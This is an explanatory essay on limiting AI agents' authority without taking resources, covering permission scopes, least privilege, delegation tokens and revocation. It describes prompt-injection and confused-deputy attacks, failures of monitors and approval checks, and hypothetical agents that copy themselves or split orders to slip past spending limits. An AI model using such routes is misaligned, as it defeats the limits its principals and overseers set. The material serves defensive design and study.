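# Limiting what an AI system may do while leaving its resources and ownership intact

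## The difference between restricting a power and taking a resource

When a state suspends a driver's license, the driver may no longer drive but still owns the car. Similarly, a company, a cloud provider or a court can forbid or prevent some of an AI system's actions without taking its resources (the computing power, data, model weights, money and accounts that it runs on or manages) or changing who owns them. Taking a resource is blunter, and can mean cutting off the processors, emptying the account, or handing either one to somebody else.

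Road traffic law has measures of both kinds and several in between. *Suspension of driver's license*, a provision in the Illinois vehicle code, covers only the temporary withdrawal of a person's license or privilege to drive on public highways and does not affect the car. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes harsher measures that do. These include special license plates that let police stop a car to check the driver while relatives go on using it, seizure of the plates, a boot that immobilizes the car on the offender's own property, storage in a public lot, and finally forfeiture, in which the state confiscates the car and sells it. Only forfeiture changes the owner, but storage can come close in practice. Fees range from $18 to $95 a day, which can use up most of a cheap car's value, and its owner may abandon it rather than pay.

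States impound or immobilize cars because suspending a license often fails on its own. Many offenders keep driving, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*. A suspension depends on the driver's obedience and the chance of a police stop, whereas a boot physically stops the car from moving. An evaluation in Ohio found fewer repeat offenses after immobilization, and NHTSA links Ontario's seven-day impoundment to a 29% drop in re-offending within three months of the end of a suspension. Follow-up studies in Canada found no fall in alcohol-related crashes or deaths among drivers at large, so the evidence suggests that impoundment restrains offenders but gives little reason to think it deters anyone else.

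### The purchasing agent, and what "the system" means

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy parts. An agent is a model joined to tools, memory and credentials so that it can act as well as answer. A credential, or token, is a digital record that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do something. This agent reads requests from staff, searches a supplier database, compares quotes and places orders from a budget of $10,000. The company is its principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. The agent owns none of the resources it uses. The company owns the database and the money, which sits in the company's bank account. A cloud provider owns the processors and rents them out. The developer that sells access to the model owns its weights, which are the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's output.

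"The AI system" could mean several things here. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the agent that someone configures around it, the running process, and the authority that a person or organization has delegated. *SIA* (2026) calls everything in an agent that is fixed code rather than model output the scaffold, or harness. This includes the system prompt (standing text that frames the task) and the code that routes requests to tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly counts weights as part of the model, but not a system prompt or a database that the model searches. By that definition, the supplier database is part of the purchasing system but not part of its model.

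A restriction usually applies only to a model's weights, to one agent's credential, or to one running process. If the developer retrains the weights so that the model can no longer write code, every agent that runs on the new weights loses that ability, including agents at other companies, while any surviving copy of the old weights keeps it. If a company narrows what its purchasing agent's credential permits, the same model is unaffected everywhere else. Stopping a process ends only one running copy, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that thousands of copies of a single configuration may be running at once.

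A spending limit can fail if it applies to the wrong unit. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an imagined assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to finish a household chore. If the purchasing agent did that, a $10,000 limit on each running copy would let the eighteen of them spend $180,000. A limit on the account would hold the total at $10,000 however many copies there were. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the thing to govern in the case of Anthropic's model Claude is the base model, each customized deployment or each conversation thread, and they worry that a penalty aimed at the wrong one will deter nothing. A restriction aimed at the wrong one would leave the system a way around it.

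Many organizations would struggle to apply so specific a restriction. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them inherit credentials meant for people. If the purchasing agent shares a key with the accounting software, the company cannot withdraw the agent's access without also stopping the software.

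### Lacking a power and being forbidden to use it

"Power" is ambiguous too. The purchasing agent has a physical power to send a payment, because money moves when it issues the right command. It may also have a legal power, the ability to change somebody's legal position, for instance by committing the company to a contract. In 1913, the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld found that lawyers used the word "right" for at least four different things, including legal powers, and he separated them.

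In Hohfeld's scheme, the opposite of a power is a disability. An owner has the power to transfer title by selling, while a stranger has a disability because nothing the stranger signs will transfer the title. A privilege is the absence of a duty not to act, and its opposite is that duty. A person can have a power without the privilege of using it. For example, if a landowner promises one neighbor never to sell to another, the landowner loses the privilege of making that sale, as far as the first neighbor is concerned, but keeps the power to make it. If the sale goes ahead, the second neighbor gets the land and the first has a claim for breach of promise.

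Appointing an agent, in the ordinary legal sense, is on this analysis a grant of powers. The principal lets someone else change the principal's legal position and is exposed to whatever that person does within the grant. This legal power is separate from the physical power to make a payment, and removing either one leaves the other in place. Suppose the company wants no single order above $500, and the purchasing agent places one for $900. If the company only wrote the limit into the agent's instructions, the order may well bind it, and the breach is an internal matter. If it told suppliers in advance that the agent's authority stops at $500, the agent was under a disability and the order should bind nobody. If it only set its payment service to reject anything over $500, no money moves, but the agent may already have emailed a legally binding order. The company could then owe $900 that its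 payment service is set to block.

On this view, suspending a license takes away a privilege. The driver now has a duty not to drive but keeps every physical means of doing so, which is why so many people keep driving after a suspension.

### Ownership as a bundle

Ownership also comes apart. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), studied fisheries and other shared resources and found that talk of "common property" lumped together quite different arrangements. They distinguished five rights:

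- access, the right to enter a defined physical property;
- withdrawal, the right to take its products, such as fish or water (in effect, use);
- management, the right to regulate how others use the resource and to improve it;
- exclusion, the right to decide who gets access and how that access may pass to others;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease the rights of management or exclusion.

People hold these rights in different combinations. Salmon fishers in Alaska with a state permit may fish, and may even sell the permit, but have no direct part in making the rules, so Schlager and Ostrom call them authorized users. Cod fishers in Newfoundland are proprietors because they run the lottery for fishing spots and restrict it to locals, but cannot sell that authority. Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, Mexico, count as full owners because they can sell their patches of seabed outright.

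The purchasing agent has no rights of its own, but the company can let it exercise some of the company's. By default, the agent is roughly in the position of the Alaskan permit holder, because it enters the database and draws on the budget under rules that others wrote. The company could also let it approve new suppliers (management) or issue credentials to helper agents (exclusion).

Four designs restrict the purchasing agent in different ways without taking the resource. A permission scope sets which actions the agent may take, on which objects and in what amounts, and software outside the model checks that it stays within these limits. Revocable delegation lets a principal grant part of its authority and later withdraw it. Usually, that authority can narrow but never widen as one agent passes it to the next, a rule called attenuation. A capability limit works inside the model, by removing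 an ability through further training (unlearning) or by locking it. Limits on the use of assets cap spending or computing. The most extreme is a freeze, which bans using or transferring an asset but leaves title with its owner.

| Restriction | What the agent loses | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Credential opens only approved suppliers' records | Access to the rest of the database | All its rights, including its staff's full access |
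| Payment service refuses orders above $500 | Withdrawal above that sum per order | All its rights |
| Agent may not pass its credentials on | Exclusion: it can no longer let helpers in | All its rights |
| Company revokes the payment credential | All withdrawal from the budget | All its rights, including that of issuing a new credential |
| Cap on processor hours | Withdrawal beyond the cap | Its rental contract; the cloud provider keeps title |
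| Developer removes the model's ability to write code | None of the five rights, only the means to do some tasks | All its rights, though its other agents on those weights lose the ability too |
| Court freezes the account | All withdrawal | Title, and little else until the freeze ends |
| State confiscates the account | Everything | Nothing |

The scheme fits money slightly less well, because the main way to use money is to transfer it. A fisher can use a fishing ground for years without selling it, but a ban on transferring a bank balance is almost a ban on using it. A freeze therefore limits use of the $10,000 much more than a ban on resale would limit use of the database.

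Management needs particular care because, as Schlager and Ostrom stress, exercising a right is different from helping to define the rights that people will exercise in future. They regard the second as the source of real authority. In software too, if the purchasing agent can edit the setting that holds its $500 ceiling, the ceiling is only a default.

### Whose resources they are

Today the resources AI agents use belong to people and companies. The agents have no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, and any authority they have comes from a human or an organization. "Leaving ownership intact" therefore means preserving the ownership rights of the company, the developer or the cloud provider. A company that narrows its own agent's permissions is exercising its right of management and gives up nothing. When a court or a regulator imposes the limit, the company's own bundle of property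 rights may shrink, which gives it something to object to.

Some writers propose instead that the system, or a corporation it runs, hold property itself. Arbel and colleagues would create an "algorithmic corporation" that AIs run and humans own, with property in its own name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) would let societies give AI systems selected rights and duties, possibly including the right to hold property. Under such an arrangement, a restriction would stop the system or the corporation it runs from using something it still owns, and it is reasonable to ask whether keeping ownership gives it any reason to accept the restriction. That question applies much less to the purchasing agent, which owns nothing.

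The two cases may overlap. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its human owner dies. It would physically control money, but nobody would be left to exercise an owner's rights over it.

### Least privilege, and how to judge a restriction

For half a century, the standard rule in computer security has been the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. For example, an agent that has access to $10,000 and is buying $400 worth of bolts needs neither the payroll records nor the other $9,600. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with suggesting the principle, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made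 it widely known.

Levchenko's (2017) university lecture slides, *Principles*, reproduce the key page of the 1975 paper. The main reason given there for least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege has been misused. Two neighboring principles matter as much for AI agents. One is to deny access by default and list what is permitted. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. The other is to check every access, because a service that remembers an earlier approval to save time may keep honoring it after the principal has revoked the permission.

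Two words in this older literature can mislead. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use something, whereas AI researchers use the word for something a model can do, such as write working code. A "principal" in the glossary is whoever receives an authorization, but in the law of agency it is whoever grants one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) draws a broader distinction between capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control covers barriers around a system as well as abilities inside it, so all four designs fall mainly under it. Bostrom also included incentives, meaning arranging a system's surroundings so that good behavior benefits it, and the argument about letting a system keep property belongs there. The distinction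 is less clear for trained models. Training can remove an ability, or it can leave the ability in place and make the model reluctant to use it, and the two may look identical from outside until somebody finds a prompt that brings the ability out.

We can judge any of these restrictions by asking what it blocks, what it leaves intact, who enforces it, how someone can undo it, and how it fails. The suspended license blocks lawful driving but leaves the driver free to sell or lend the car. The police enforce it when they happen to stop the driver. It ends on a date the state has set, and it fails whenever the driver drives anyway.

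The $500 ceiling blocks any larger single payment, but not twenty payments of exactly $500, which would use up the whole budget. The company keeps its money, its database and its rented processors. The payment service is the enforcement point, the place where a forbidden action is stopped, and anyone who can change its settings can lift the limit in a minute. The ceiling can fail by blocking the purchase of a $600 pump that the factory urgently needs, in which case someone will complain the same afternoon. It can also fail by letting through a $900 order that the agent has split in two, which may not be discovered until an audit.

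## Permission scopes checked outside the model

The $500 ceiling in the payment service is a very small permission scope. A fuller one might let the purchasing agent search the supplier database, request quotes, and order factory parts from approved suppliers at up to $500 an order. How well such a scope protects the company depends on where the check runs and how closely the scope matches the agent's work.

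### One order, from proposal to record

Suppose a worker asks an AI agent to buy 200 steel bolts. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here the function places an order, and the arguments are the supplier, the item, the quantity and the $400 price. The runtime, ordinary software around the model, reads the call before anything leaves the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues that this is the moment to decide what the agent may do. The worker, the model that chose the supplier, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the order can all be different parties, so a valid credential alone does not show that anybody authorized this particular order.

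The runtime attaches the agent's credential and sends the order to the payment service, which is the enforcement point. The service uses the credential to confirm that the request comes from the purchasing agent, acting for this company (authentication). To decide whether the order is allowed (authorization), it compares the action (placing an order), the object (this supplier's account) and the amount ($400) with the company's policy. It then approves the order, refuses it or holds it for a person. In every case, it records the request, the decision and the reason so that the company can later trace the order back to the worker. The model receives the answer as text. After a refusal, it may pick a cheaper supplier, ask the worker what to do or try to get around the block.

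A permission system can enforce the wrong rule even when every step works correctly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, imagine a user who lets an agent send one approved summary to one person, Alice. The written policy contains both limits, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and will deliver any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang require E, the set of effects that the installed credentials and checks let through, to be a subset of A, the set that the policy allows. In the purchasing case, the system fails this test if the policy names approved suppliers but the credential contains only the $500 limit. The opposite mismatch, in which E is too small, blocks useful work but lets nothing improper through.

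### Why the model's intentions make no difference

A limit written into the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. A payment service that enforces a $500 limit itself will refuse a $900 payment however capable the model is, and whether the model made a mistake, obeyed a malicious email or was pursuing its own aim.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a formal guarantee that an agent's limits hold whatever the model does, for a design in which a separate component issues all of the agent's credentials. The guarantee rests on four assumptions. The most demanding, according to the paper, is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. This assumption fails if, for example, the purchasing agent can also use a web browser in which an employee is still logged in to a supplier's shop with the company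 card on file, because an order placed there never reaches the payment service's check. Credentials stored inside tools, and tokens that a tool server has kept from earlier work, can also let the agent act without going through the issuer.

The check also has to be out of the agent's reach. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, that run on their users' own machines. In all four, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code may be able to tamper with the file controls. The agents also keep security guidance in text files that the model reads, and later text can override it. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. Pirch and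 colleagues think that well-known operating system techniques would mitigate many of these flaws, which suggests that the flaws come more from how people have built these agents than from the idea of an outside check.

### From the list of tools to the data that come back

A company can set a scope at several levels, and each lets through something that a finer one could catch.

| Level | A rule for the purchasing agent | What the rule still lets through |
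|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model has no tool for deleting supplier records | Any use of its other tools |
| Calls | It may place orders only while a staff request is open | An order of any size, to any supplier |
| Arguments | The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is $500 or less | An order for the wrong part |
| Returned data | The database returns prices and addresses but not bank details | Misuse of the prices and addresses |

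*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but do not authorize each call. For example, a framework may hide the deletion tool from an agent without checking whether a particular order the agent places should go through.

Checking arguments requires software that can interpret them. This is easy for a dollar amount but hard for a shell command, since a single line can read a file, delete it or send it to another computer. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents with four tools, which are used to read, write and edit files and to run shell commands. CapScope intercepts each call before it runs and can block it, in which case it sends the model the reason. For shell commands, it recognizes certain programs that only read or navigate.

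Other systems check permissions at a lower level, on the web requests a browser sends or the processes a computer runs. As Zhou and Zhang note, these checks can cover routes that a check on tool calls misses. But it can be hard to tell from a web request that somebody is making a purchase, so the rules become harder to write.

### Fixed roles and scopes computed for each task

Most companies assign permissions by role. Everyone in purchasing gets the same set, and so does an AI purchasing agent, whether it is buying bolts or only looking up an address. Employers accepted this for people because changing an employee's permissions for every task would take somebody's time. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions in a fraction of a second.

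Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 made-up tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task was labeled with the minimum permissions it needed, out of fifteen. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict those permissions from the task description, then tested it on the other 100. Each permission granted added 1, 2 or 3 points of exposure depending on its risk, so granting all fifteen exposed 31 points per task. Limiting each department to the permissions for its role removed 27.9% of that exposure. Limiting each task to the permissions the model predicted removed 84.2%, and combining the two limits removed 84.4%.

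The extra 0.2 points came from two tasks in which the role limit removed a permission the task needed. The score counts every removed permission as a gain, even one removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The rate of false denials therefore matters too, and it was high. The classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, and in 23% with the role limit added. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use: false denials in fewer than 10% of tasks, and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model working from six examples, denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

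With a 21% false denial rate, about one in five of the purchasing agent's jobs would stall until somebody stepped in. The security benefit is also less certain than the 84% figure makes it appear, because Noyan tested only legitimate tasks and no attacks. The classifier reads the task description, so if an attacker can alter that description, the classifier will grant the permissions the altered version seems to need.

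### When a person has to approve

The usual remedy for a false denial is to ask a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa quote an approval rate of 93% from Anthropic's account of March 2026. By August, the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

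A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. The August article reports a more telling experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. But their settings suggest otherwise. People tend to widen a scope that interrupts them too often, and 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

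Asking users fewer, larger questions may work better. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic instead let the classifier decide most cases. The classifier sits outside the acting model, but it is also a learned system and gives no guarantee like that of the $500 comparison. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of a set of attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to find its weaknesses.

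### Programmable policies

Companies can also write the rules as code. *Progent* (2025) wraps an agent's tools to check every call against a set of rules before it runs. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions and can specify a fallback if the call is refused. For the purchasing agent, a rule might allow the order function for orders of up to $500 from approved suppliers, and otherwise direct the model to a manager. Progent can also use a language model to write rules for the user's request and revise them as results come in.

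*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections. First, people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Second, the rules cover only tool calls, so they don't stop harmful text in the agent's written answer. Third, if a tool returns text from an attacker, the model that revises the rules may loosen them. Zhou and Zhang describe Progent as requiring approval before a policy expands, which answers the third objection as long as the approver reads the requests.

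MiniScope starts from the permissions that online services already publish and, according to Zhou and Zhang, selects those that cover an agent's proposed plan. It also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. Broader permissions contain narrower ones, and MiniScope uses an optimization program to find the sufficient set with the lowest penalty under a chosen measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether there is only one such set. If the purchasing agent could do a job with permission either to read every supplier record or to edit a single one, the principle of least privilege would not determine which to grant, because neither permission contains the other. Whoever set the penalties would decide.

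An agent's plan matters at least as much as its permissions. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records on the company's own machines, while the other retrieves a larger set and sends it to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to it, so a perfect optimizer would grant them all, even though the first plan would do the job with less access. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent look for a plan that fits its existing permissions before it asks for more.

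### Scopes wider than the task

Excess permission is common. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and confirmed that 6,590 of them could do more than their task required. Its restrictions cut the number of actions that ran beyond the task's needs by 88.56% without stopping legitimate work. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. A common type of access token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the token's user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository requires only two of these tools, both read-only.

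A narrower token would fix that task and get in the way of the next one. Their proposal, elastic least privilege, lets authority stretch and spring back. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more for a limited time, inside an envelope that its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills slowly, and when the budget is empty the agent drops back to its baseline. The cost per minute is

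s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), where s = 1/(1 − φ).

Each w measures how powerful one borrowed permission is, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for requests that closely follow earlier ones. φ measures how near the session is to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world in the same session. s is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are, and the issuer always refuses the third.

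In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent fixes a fault in public code. It borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds read and write access together for six minutes at 14 units a minute, spending 93 units in all. Requesting both at the start, for twenty minutes, would have cost 240. Later the agent reads a planted message telling it to collect private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private repositories, but the issuer refuses the step that would publish their contents, and within 18 minutes the budget runs out and the access lapses. The example is an illustrative simulation with settings chosen to make the model's behavior visible, and they ran no experiment. They concede that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can happen in seconds. The guarantees would hold for any positive costs, so the pricing is useful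 mainly if agents respond to it.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether they do. They used 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, any of which could finish the job. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error and a second call worked. Eight models ran every scenario under five conditions:

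- no extra information;
- an instruction to prefer the least privilege;
- a label on each tool giving its privilege and cost;
- the instruction and the labels together;
- labels of the same format that gave only a response time.

Nothing stopped a model from choosing a powerful tool. The privilege labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while the response-time labels did not reduce it. On most models, though, labels alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until each ordinary tool had failed once. Combining labels with instruction worked better, in the best case raising the share of scenarios that a model finished without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, nearly half of the scenarios ended some other way, so the labels are easy to add but a poor replacement for enforcement.

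### The confused deputy

Even a scope that fits the task exactly can fail to prevent misuse. Suppose a supplier's quote contains an instruction for the purchasing agent to order 50 extra valves. The agent orders them from an approved supplier for $450. The payment service approves the payment because the agent's credential is valid and the amount is within the limit. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy because someone without its authority has misled it into using that authority on their behalf. The planted message in the GitHub example imitates a reported attack in which text in a public repository steered an agent into publishing its user's private repositories.

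Surapani and colleagues conclude that the enforcement point needs to check where a request came from as well as who granted the authority. It can then accept an order that began with a staff request and reject one that began with a sentence in a quote. CapScope applies part of this idea by setting a task's maximum permissions before the agent has seen any outside text, so nothing it reads later can expand them. But the maximum permissions for a purchasing task have to include ordering, so they would still allow the agent to order the extra valves.

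CaMeL goes further and separates planning from data processing. In the purchasing case, one part of the system would see only the worker's request and write the plan: get quotes, pick the cheapest, order 200 bolts. Another part would read the quotes and return values such as prices. According to Zhou and Zhang, an interpreter tracks which values depend on which and checks them against a policy at every tool call. Text in a quote, such as the line about valves, could not add a step to the plan, but it could still supply a bad value, such as a false price that wins the supplier the order.

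In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each action as a short Scala program that fills a place in a larger program, and the compiler checks it as if a developer had typed it there. The code can use only the functions and data that the larger program makes available at that place. If none of them can send mail, code that tries to send mail does not compile and never runs. In one example, the model's code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return a sentence where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. An optional check also stops code from keeping access to a file or network connection for later use. Code can get around these limits through two features of the language, one of which launches outside programs, unless the developer turns on a safe mode.

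Zhao and colleagues ran 949 planted attacks against LACUNA and compared the results with figures from CaMeL's paper. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, seven attacks succeeded against LACUNA and none against CaMeL. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one succeeded against each. The comparison does not include an undefended agent, so it does not show how many attacks the defenses stopped. The two systems differed far more in how many tasks they completed. With Gemini, CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks and LACUNA completed 63.6%. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81.4% of office tasks and LACUNA completed 55.5%.

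LACUNA also reduces performance when nobody is attacking. On a test of customer service conversations, it solved 76.0% of tasks, compared with 90.0% for the same model with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the results "on par". They acknowledge that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing something the task legitimately needs. For the valves, the remaining safeguard is a check against the original request, which asked only for 200 bolts.

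### Permissions that are harmless singly

An agent that can both read the supplier database and email suppliers can send one supplier another's prices, even though either permission is harmless alone. If the agent also reads quotes from strangers, a stranger can write a quote that tells it to send those prices. Elastic least privilege forbids this combination.

Noyan tested fixed rules against such pairs of permissions. One rule removed web access from any task that could also read uploaded files, and another did the same, in all but one department, for tasks that could read the database. When the rules ran behind a working task classifier, they were never triggered. Without a working classifier, they reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The rule on uploaded files blocked the tasks in one department,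 and the rule on the database blocked them in the other two. Roles in those departments included the right to read the files or database, so the rules removed web access even from tasks that did not need to read them. Of 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other, but this remedy is so far untested.

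Elastic least privilege has a similar feature. It also treats a session that has touched private data as sensitive until the session ends, even if the agent has given up its access, because the data may still be in the model's context. This rule blocks some legitimate work, so a programmer who wants an agent to move private code into a public repository needs a special exception.

These rules look at one session at a time, and a dangerous combination can be spread over several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such combinations before anything runs. The method arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments and defines a distance between two actions a and b:

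d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F lies between 1 and 2 and grows with the resources' sensitivity. Two highly sensitive resources in different divisions can have a distance of 1, while two in the same small office have a distance close to 0.

The method next draws an arrow from one agent to another if the distance between the things they can act on reaches a threshold and either the first can write something that the second reads or the two can exchange messages. It then checks whether any agent controls a permission that another agent further along the arrows will use, whether any agent can influence the one that approves its own access, and whether linked agents can together reach areas that the company wants to keep apart.

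In Parisel's example, one agent writes market-risk reports and files evidence for a review. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve a release, which the first agent can then use. Each permission looks ordinary, but together they let the first agent influence the decision that gives it access. A company could have a person make that decision, or take the evidence from a source the first agent cannot write to.

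The method issues warnings but blocks nothing by itself. It flags what agents could do together, without evidence that they do it, so a large company might get many warnings about harmless arrangements. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. In this example, the distance and the threshold are both 0.21875, so a threshold of 0.22 would have removed both the arrow and the warning.

Numerical limits also add up across agents, as with the eighteen copies of the purchasing agent that each had a $10,000 limit. Zhou and Zhang consider an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two helpers. They propose a shared record in which a helper must reserve the purchase before making it, so that once one helper has reserved it, the other can't buy a second item.

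## Delegation that can be withdrawn

A permission scope defines what the purchasing agent may do while its credential is valid. The company also needs a way to end that authority when the job is over, when the agent misbehaves, or when the developer replaces the model behind it. How hard this is depends on how the company granted the authority and how far the agent has passed it on.

### How a person authorizes an agent

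A user can let an agent buy a flight by putting a credit card number in its prompt and asking it to keep to a budget. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that such a budget is only as reliable as the model. To be sure of withdrawing the authority afterwards, the user would have to cancel the card.

Their alternative extends two protocols that much of the internet already uses. OAuth 2.0 lets one online service use a person's account at another, as when a calendar application reads an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. Suppose the company's purchasing manager sets up the agent in this way. The manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people's identities, and registers the agent there. Three tokens then describe the arrangement:

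- the user's ID token, which the provider signs and which identifies the manager;
- the agent's ID token, which identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations;
- the delegation token, which the manager signs and which refers to the other two, sets out what the agent may do, and contains an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation.

A supplier can use these tokens to confirm that an order comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for this manager, and that the order is within the agent's authority. Because the delegation token is separate, the manager can withdraw it and still log in as before. The company's money and data stay where they were. A person can also give one assistant separate credentials for work and for private life, and revoke either without affecting the other.

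### Passing on less authority, never more

The purchasing agent may want help from other agents. If it gives a helper its own key, the helper gets everything the agent has. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, require attenuation instead, so that each agent passes on only the part of its authority that the smaller task needs. A chain of three grants might run as follows:

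1. The company lets the purchasing agent read quotes and place orders with any approved supplier, up to $500 an order, for 30 days.
2. The purchasing agent lets a fastener agent do the same with three of those suppliers, up to $200 an order, for one day.
3. The fastener agent lets a quote reader read one supplier's quotes for an hour. It may not order anything.

If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of actions that these grants allow, then S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁. An attacker who takes over the quote reader can read one supplier's quotes for at most an hour. If the fastener agent instead tried to give its helper a limit of $1,000, the effective limit would still be $200, because the service applies every limit in the chain ($500, $200 and $1,000).

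Tomašev and colleagues suggest building such tokens on existing formats, including one from 2014 called macaroons. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction to it by running the restriction through a one-way mathematical function, using the token's current signature as the key. The result replaces that signature. Nobody can run the function backwards, so a helper that receives the narrower token cannot recover the wider one. The service holds the original secret, so it can recompute the sequence of signatures and check each restriction. In Tomašev and colleagues' example, the token gives read-only access to one Google Drive folder.

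Attenuation narrows each grant but does not limit how many grants an agent makes, so the company still needs a limit on the shared account. Tomašev and colleagues also want separate permissions for delegating, since an agent that is good at buying bolts may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust. The agent might have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer. Common tools lag behind these designs. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting models to tools, gives a caller full use of a tool or none and has no built-in way to pass on read-only access.

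Authority granted through macaroons can be hard to withdraw. An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting whoever issued it, so the company may not know that the quote reader's token exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved". If the manager revokes the purchasing agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation to tokens that have already been passed along a chain of other agents. The white paper describes standards by which an identity provider can notify services of a security event or order them to end a session, but these work only for services that have adopted them. Agents could instead ask the issuer for each narrower token. The issuer would then have a record of every grant, but it would have to be reachable whenever an agent needed a new token.

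### Five ways for authority to end

Surapani and colleagues list events that could justify withdrawing an agent's authority: the end of the task, a leaked credential, a changed prompt or model, the removal of a tool, unusual patterns of calls, and signs that somebody has planted instructions in the agent's input or memory. They recommend recording an agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, and keeping the record after the agent's authority ends. If a company deleted the agent's identity instead, it could lose the evidence of who had authorized a disputed order.

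**Expiry** ends authority without anyone having to act. The service compares the expiry time in the token with its own clock and refuses the token once that time has passed. However, expiry can't end authority early, so a company that discovers a problem ten minutes into a one-hour token has to wait another fifty minutes.

**Explicit revocation** can end authority at any time, provided someone notices the problem and the revocation reaches every service that accepts the token. A service that is offline or has stored an earlier approval may keep accepting the token.

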